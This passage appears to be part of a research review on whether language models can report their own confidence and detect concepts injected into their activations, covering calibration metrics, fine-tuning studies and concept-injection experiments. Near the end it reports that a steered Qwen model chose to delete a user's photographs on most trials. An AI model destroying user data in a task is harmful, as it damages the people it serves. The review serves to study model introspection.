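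$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. The average error was 0.29 for instruction-tuned models and 0.19 for base models. More spread-out scores correlated better with answer probabilities but also tended to be further from them.

A finer scale can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano answer each question 16 times and took a vote. Simple majority voting was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three verbal confidence levels raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 instead raised it to 78.3%. Some of the numeric scale's advantage may come from its more extreme weights, since a score of 0 removed a vote entirely, while a vote marked "Uncertain" still counted a third as much as one marked "Very confident".

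A model that uses more distinct confidence values does not necessarily convey more information. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence between 0 and 1. On trivia questions, the model used 81 different values when they added a little random noise to the training targets and 12 when they did not. Across all the question sets, the AUC was almost the same, at 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without.

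### From one confidence format to another

If different formats draw on the same internal estimate, training a model in one might improve its answers in another. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the second, it saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly.

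The training targets came from the model's own behaviour. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the most common one appeared. For the numeric task, they converted this consistency into the accuracy typical of that level of consistency. For the pairwise task, the target was the question with the more consistent answers. Training worked well on similar questions. On school maths problems, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Its overall accuracy barely changed, so better answers do not explain the gains.

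The next table averages the model's results over three question sets from areas outside its training: medicine, law and common misconceptions. The numeric column gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The pairwise column gives the chance of choosing the question with the more consistent answers.

| Trained on | Numeric confidence | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 0.65 | 0.60 |
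| Numeric confidence | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Pairwise choice | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Training on one task did not help with the other, but training on both produced the best results on each. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same lack of transfer. Joint training improved its numeric confidence too, but the model scored lower on the pairwise task than after pairwise training alone (0.66 against 0.69).

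Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn separate routines for rating their confidence numerically and for comparing their confidence on two questions, rather than using one signal for both. Separate routines are plausible, but they could still draw on one signal. The network could have a single estimate of its confidence, with one mapping that turns it into a number and another that uses it to compare two questions. Training could then improve the first mapping without changing the second or the estimate. Comparing the activations that each task uses would test more directly whether the tasks share a signal.

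Another training experiment did find transfer. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* describes training Llama 3.1 8B on the Delegate Game, using only labels for whether to answer or delegate, with no confidence ratings. Afterwards, the model's stated confidence followed the uncertainty in its direct answers more closely. The activations behind its ratings also contained more information about that uncertainty as training progressed. Altering these activations changed the stated confidence while mostly preserving the accuracy of the answers.

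This fits with Ackerman's finding that decisions in the game usually followed baseline entropy more closely than stated confidence did. If the model already has a usable signal, learning when to delegate may make it easier to use that signal in a rating. Delegating and rating both involve judging one question at a time, which may be why skill carried over between them but not between ratings and pairwise choices. The two studies used different models and measured success differently, so this explanation needs to be tested by training one model on the Delegate Game and then evaluating it on both ratings and pairwise choices.

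A simple yes or no is the most restrictive way to ask about confidence. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models in a separate conversation whether they knew the answer to a question. Simply counting how often the reply matched the result is unreliable when a model nearly always says yes. Gemini 3 Flash's replies matched its results 90.7% of the time, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by saying yes every time. The researchers therefore used a measure from signal detection theory:

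$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often the model replies yes for questions it answers correctly, and the false alarm rate is how often it replies yes for questions it gets wrong. The function $z$ converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A model whose replies don't distinguish the two kinds of question scores 0. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.94. Training raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 0.29 to 1.02.

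Park and colleagues also calculated a two-option version of the expected rating, which is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Before training, this measure gave Qwen2.5 3B an AUC of about 0.60. Under the usual normal-distribution assumptions, the model's plain yes/no replies correspond to an AUC of about 0.58, so the probabilities added very little information to the collapsed replies.

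Training can also teach a model to report something other than its accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. On more distant ones, they followed the consistency of the model's answers:

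$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 M}$$

$H$ is the answer entropy in bits and $M$ is the number of options. If a model gives one of four letters a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whether that letter is right or wrong, but its chance of answering correctly is 97% if the letter is right and 1% if it is wrong. A model that reports its consistency will therefore sound confident about mistakes it makes consistently. On medical questions from topics outside its training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy.

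Accuracy matters more to users, but consistency is arguably closer to what introspection should reveal, because it is a fact about the model, whereas accuracy also depends on the world. These trained models are a strange case of self-knowledge, however, because the training left them unable to answer the questions, and they were predicting their own behaviour from before it.

Before training, the models' written confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers then read confidence from a trained probe on the activations instead of from the models' text. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison changes the format as well as the training. Calculating expected ratings for the models before training would have shown how much of their confidence signal was already present in the probabilities they assigned to each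 rating.

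## Reporting states planted in the model's activations

Researchers can check a confidence rating against a model's accuracy, but for most internal states they have no independent record of the right answer. Concept injection provides this record by creating the state. The experimenter takes a pattern that represents a known concept, adds it to the model's activations without changing the text, and asks the model whether it notices anything.

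### How concept injection works

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, published the method in October 2025 and tried it on Anthropic's Claude models. He began by finding an activation pattern for each of 50 words. For "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}$$

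He then added this pattern to the model's activations $h$ at the same layer during the test, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Real patterns contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the activations for "bread" are (2, 1, 5) and the average for other words is (2, 0, 3), the difference is (0, 1, 2). Injecting this difference at strength 2 adds (0, 2, 4) to the model's activations.

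In the test prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it, then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. They start the injection just before this question and continue it while the model replies.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scores the reply. A reply succeeds only if the tested model claims to notice an injected thought, names the right concept, makes the claim before it mentions the concept, and writes coherently.

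### What Claude reported

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. No production model claimed to notice a thought in 100 control trials without an injection, so the false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. These control trials serve as the baseline because free-text answers have no fixed set of options from which to calculate a chance level. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking Opus unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the injections did not make it answer yes.

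The result depends heavily on injection strength. Models usually don't report a weak injection, and when the injection is strong, the concept dominates the reply. For example, a strong injection of "vegetables" led to a reply that fruits and vegetables are good for the speaker. Sometimes a model denied noticing anything but still wrote about the injected concept: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

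In another reply, the model denied noticing anything, mentioned amphitheaters in passing, said this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Under a one-word limit, this reply would have been "no". In free text it ends as a "yes", but it fails the scoring rule because the model mentioned amphitheaters before reporting the injected thought.

The wording of the question matters too. When Lindsey asked Opus only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested introspection. He also considered whether Opus claims to detect a thought because this gives it an opening to mention the concept. To rule this out, he told Opus it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%.

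Training made a difference as well. None of the base models he tested reported injections correctly more often than they gave false alarms.

### Noticing a change without identifying it

Lindsey's score combines noticing an injection with naming the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, March 2026) measured the two separately in free-text replies from two large open models, using 821 concepts. The table gives the range across injection layers.

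| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These detection rates aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies, while Lindsey counted them as failures. If half the replies were incoherent, a 50% detection rate under Lederman and Mahowald's rule would be 25% under Lindsey's. Qwen's false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%, given the small number of control trials.

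When Qwen reported detecting a thought but named the wrong one, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words with no evident connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify what it is.

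Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept word, such as "Bread", before asking about injected thoughts. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Some correct names therefore seem to occur because the injection pushes the model towards the word as it writes.

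Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35. A 20-word limit would therefore keep most wrong guesses but cut off many correct names at layer 35. It would affect detection much less, because the model's claim to have noticed something was often clear from the first token of its reply.

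Some detections may be false, too. With an injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also answered yes on 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it detected injections into itself more often than it gave either of these answers. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had itself.

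### Yes-or-no answers and the signal behind them

A yes-or-no format needs no second model to judge free text, but it makes a bias towards "yes" look like detection. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought in a sentence and compared the logits for YES and NO. Without an injection, the logit for YES was 3.96 below that for NO. A strong injection at the first layer moved the logits towards YES on 97.3% of trials, where chance is 50%.

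They then injected the same concepts while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection raised YES by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. The two shifts correlated at 0.999 across all layers and strengths. The injection had made Llama more likely to say yes to any question, so its answers were not evidence of introspection.

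Scoring logits instead of text affected how large this false success looked. A gain of 3.19 raises the probability of YES from about 2% to 32%, counting only the two answers, but still leaves its logit 0.77 below that of NO. At temperature 0, the model would typically have written NO both times.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a more specific signal that isn't visible in the text. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed first exchange, then stopped the injection and asked about it. The model could still use the activations stored from the first exchange, but the text of the conversation contained no clue. Its reply began with "The answer is", and they measured the probability that the next token would be "yes".

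That probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Detecting the difference reliably from sampled replies alone would take roughly 40,000 replies in each condition. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The signal was much stronger inside the network. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into token probabilities in the same way the network converts its final activations. On trials with an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in replies that denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal.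 Injection lowered this ratio for ordinary questions whose answer is no, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the increase.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test why the signal fades, but the cause may be training that discourages models from claiming unusual abilities. They cite work by Macar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B, in which removing activation directions linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

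Prompt wording had large effects that differed between models. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on trials with an injection and the accuracy on trials without one. Chance is 50%.

| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The 32B model scored highest, at 84%, on a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, with meaningless filler text in place of the document. However, an injected concept may simply be more salient, so the model could answer correctly without recognising that anyone had interfered with it.

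The researchers also had the model choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They measured how much its choice $g$ revealed about the real concept $c$ using mutual information:

$$I = \sum_{c,g} p(c,g)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,g)}{p(c)\,p(g)}$$

This measure is zero if the choices are unrelated to the concepts, and about 3.17 bits if the model always chooses correctly. The document raised it from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt raised it to 1.66. With that prompt, the model nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the results show only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this point.

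Stated confidence can also reveal information that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. The models' reports separated altered from unaltered runs no better than chance (AUC 0.5007). Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every usable trial, but its stated confidence was lower when its activations had been altered (AUC 0.647). The model might have partly detected the change, or the alteration might simply have made it less certain about everything.

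### Choosing which sentence changed

Asking where a change occurred avoids the bias towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one, and had the model complete a statement with the number of the altered sentence. At the best layer and injection strength, it was right 88% of the time (chance is 10%). In another test, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. The model reached 83% accuracy (chance is 50%).

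Llama's yes-or-no answers had shown nothing beyond the general bias, so the change of format seems to have made a large difference. This is probably more because the task changed than because of how much the model could write, since both tests used one-token answers. A model can find the altered sentence among ten by comparing them with one another, but to say whether a single sentence is altered, it needs some idea of what its activations are normally like.

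The model also succeeded only when the injection was in an early layer. In the sentence test, it performed at chance for injections after about layer 8. Lindsey's best layer for Opus was much later, but his test required the model to recognise a concept, and a model can locate a disturbance without knowing what it means.

Rubin and colleagues found the same sensitivity to layer in their nine-sentence test, where chance is 11.1%. With the prompt, answer format and relative strength unchanged, OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time for injections at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6. Half of the injections were random patterns with no particular meaning. To average 89.6% at layer 0, the model must have located at least 79% of the random patterns, even if it located every real concept. The test therefore measures whether a model can detect a disturbance much more than whether it recognizes a thought.

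Rubin and colleagues also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Early in OLMo's training, the probe was 98.3% accurate while the model was at chance. The probe had an advantage because it learned from 288 labelled trials and the model saw no examples. Even in a network with random, untrained weights, the probe reached 37.2% accuracy.

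An injection thus leaves a trace of its location that a simple classifier can find, even in an untrained network. The model still has to turn that trace into an answer, and OLMo learned to do this without any post-training. This is a real ability, but it is weak evidence that a model could report the reasons for a decision, which may leave no trace that simple.

### A single token and the heads behind it

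In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues tested detection and location with one question. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words, or nowhere, and asked the model for the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only the first output token, so the model could not infer the injection from its own reply. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

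The researchers also compared answer formats directly by changing the labels while keeping each model's injection layer and strength the same. In each cell, the first figure is how often the model named the right position after an injection, and the second is how often it correctly answered "none" without one.

| Labels | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in order | 48% / 97% | 72% / 70% | 84% / 93% |
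| Letters in order | 62% / 93% | 46% / 97% | 70% / 100% |
| Number words in order | 65% / 90% | 55% / 93% | 82% / 97% |
| Digits shuffled | 44% / 90% | 36% / 13% | 62% / 90% |
| Letters shuffled | 49% / 93% | 30% / 77% | 58% / 97% |
| Number words shuffled | 58% / 73% | 27% / 27% | 39% / 50% |

Digits were the best ordered labels for Llama and Gemma but the worst for Qwen. Llama also gave many more false alarms with digits than with letters, so its success may partly reflect that digits made it more likely to name a position at all. Shuffling the labels lowered accuracy in every case. With shuffled labels, a model can't count to the affected word and has to look up its label, a step unrelated to introspection.

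The table overstates how well the models would do on concepts in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. Each cell also had only about 30 trials without an injection, so differences of around ten points in the second figure may be noise.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that produce the answer. They concentrated on attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. To test a head's role, they replaced its output in one run with its output from another and watched how the answer changed.

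In each model, they found a set of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers that influences whether the model reports a position. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the gate outputs came from an injection at one word and the router outputs came from an injection at another, the models named the router's position on 38–40% of trials and the gate's position on only 3–5%. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried information about the position.

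A model can therefore have information about where a change occurred and still deny that there was one. This may help explain the high scores in the sentence tests. Those tests had no "none" option, so a model that would normally deny a change had to name a location. Repeating the mechanistic experiment without a "none" option would show whether the gate heads matter less in that format.

### Internal changes and strange input

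Zou and colleagues regard detecting an internal anomaly as a form of introspection. Singh and colleagues disagree, because a model might have a general ability to notice oddities in either its activations or its text. In May 2026, they tested this by adding a third kind of trial to Lindsey's experiment. On these trials, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, and did not alter its activations.

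When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B detected many injections and gave few false alarms, but it often classified the text manipulation as an injected thought. That mistake is understandable, because text manipulation wasn't an option. The version with all three options is a better test, and Llama did little better on it than the one in three expected by chance. Gemma 3 27B usually answered that there had been no intervention and also failed to tell injected thoughts from text manipulations. Qwen2.5-72B seldom reported either.

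This is good evidence that these models did not recognise an injection specifically as a change to their activations. It doesn't show that they lacked access to the change. Some of the difficulty may have come from the format, since the answers often depended on the order of the options. Singh and colleagues also could not test Claude. Lindsey had found that Claude models could name a concept injected over a sentence and still copy the sentence accurately, which suggests some separation between the injected concept and the text. But he asked about the thought and the sentence in separate questions, so the test did not require the model to identify the source of an oddity.

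Their second criticism is of a different method, biofeedback. Researchers measure a model's activations along some direction as it reads a set of sentences, and label each sentence by whether the value is high or low. The model then sees several labelled examples and predicts the label of a new sentence. Ji-An and colleagues had interpreted success at this task as evidence that models can monitor their activations.

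The labels come from the activations, but a model may be able to predict them from the sentence alone. If the direction separates ethical from unethical acts, for example, the model can succeed by judging whether the act is ethical. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input representations, before the network had processed them. These classifiers usually predicted the labels about as well as the model did. In a related test about conflicting beliefs, Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of labels with 48% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only the names reached 57%.

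They also trained a new direction on randomly assigned labels, so that models could no longer infer the label from a sentence's meaning. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. This undermines the original evidence, but it doesn't prove that models have no access to their activations. A model with some access might still fail to work out from a few examples which of thousands of possible directions the labels referred to.

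The input-only classifiers do not cast the same doubt on the injection results. When the text is identical on trials with and without an injection, a classifier given only the text can't tell them apart.

### Injected pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had earlier found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), Ferrara tested whether models can report when this direction is injected. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, and some runs used versions of the Qwen models further trained not to deny feelings.

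Each model answered a neutral question during the injection. It was then asked whether anything had changed and chose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. For comparison, the same model was given the altered answer without the injection, which showed how much it could infer from the text alone.

With five options, a model guessing at random would name pain 20% of the time. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model version, wording and injection strength, the two smaller models named it in none of 120 trials. In the remaining combination, Llama named it four times with the injection and three times from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials. Extra training against denying feelings made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to report a pattern without emotional character, but it gave that answer just as often without the injection.

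The information was still in the network, because a linear probe could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy at the point where the model began its report. After training on such reports, the models named the condition on every new task. However, the training did not produce a general ability to introspect. In another experiment, Llama named all six directions it had trained on but none of five new ones, and usually called sadness "pain".

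The pain direction also affected what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deleted a user's photographs and one that turned on a lamp, it deleted the photographs on 80% of trials with the pain direction and 29% with the sadness direction.

"Pain" may be the wrong word for what the direction does. When Llama completed sentences about how it felt, the direction led it to write words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but never words for physical pain. The five options included no word for guilt or shame, so a model could have noticed the change but had no suitable label to choose. It could still have reported that something had changed, but the injection clearly increased such reports in only one of the 108 combinations for pain, sadness and fear.

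Ferrara also tried five other formats with the smaller models, including lettered options scored by probability, a choice between two states with no "nothing" option, a free description, and completing "Right now I feel". None of them revealed pain beyond what could be inferred from the text. The probabilities did show traces of some other states in Qwen. At the highest strength, injecting joy, calm, the ocean or music raised the probability of the matching option more than that of any other on 15–55% of tasks, compared with about 9% if the ranking were random. These shifts rarely changed the model's top answer.

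The injection normally stopped before the model wrote its report, so Ferrara also tried leaving it on while the model wrote. At about the strength used in the original research, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements about a neutral passage by someone else, so the injection was affecting what it wrote about emotion in general.

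It is also uncertain whether the direction represents a state of the model or just the topic of pain. Ferrara found that, at a late layer, the direction responded more to insults aimed at a coworker than to the same insults aimed at the model. Tagliabue explained in correspondence that the original team had made its comparison in the middle layers. When Ferrara repeated the measurement there, insults aimed at the model produced the strongest response in Qwen2.5-7B and roughly tied with those aimed at a coworker in the other two models. This uncertainty doesn't affect the finding that models fail to report the direction.

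### Which differences come from the format

The experiments behind Opus 4.1's 20% and OLMo's 89.6% differ in model, layer, strength, task and answer format. Zou and colleagues' comparison of labels is more useful because it keeps the injection the same. Gemma's accuracy ranged from 84% with ordered digits to 39% with shuffled number words, so the choice of answer symbols alone can more than halve a score. Reading probabilities or internal layers instead of text also changes the format, and it can reveal a signal even when the model writes "no" every time.

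Reply length probably matters more for naming an injected concept than for noticing the injection, but the evidence for this comes from when words appear in long replies. Nobody seems to have tested the same injections on a model with both a one-token limit and free text, and scored detection and naming in each format.

Other large differences do not come from the answer format. When Rubin and colleagues changed only the injection layer, OLMo's accuracy fell by more than half. The document that helped the Qwen models made Llama perform worse, although all of them answered yes or no, so that difference comes from the model and the wording. Increasing the injection strength can move a model from denying the planted state to reporting it, and then to producing nonsense. Tasks that let a model compare sentences are also easier than tasks in which it must say whether anything has changed.

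The pain study is the best evidence that output format is not always what prevents a model from reporting a planted state. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B failed to report the state in eight versions of the question, including one that allowed free text and a multiple-choice version without the option "nothing", but learned to report it after training on 80 tasks. They lacked a learned connection between the state and the words for it, which a longer reply would not provide.
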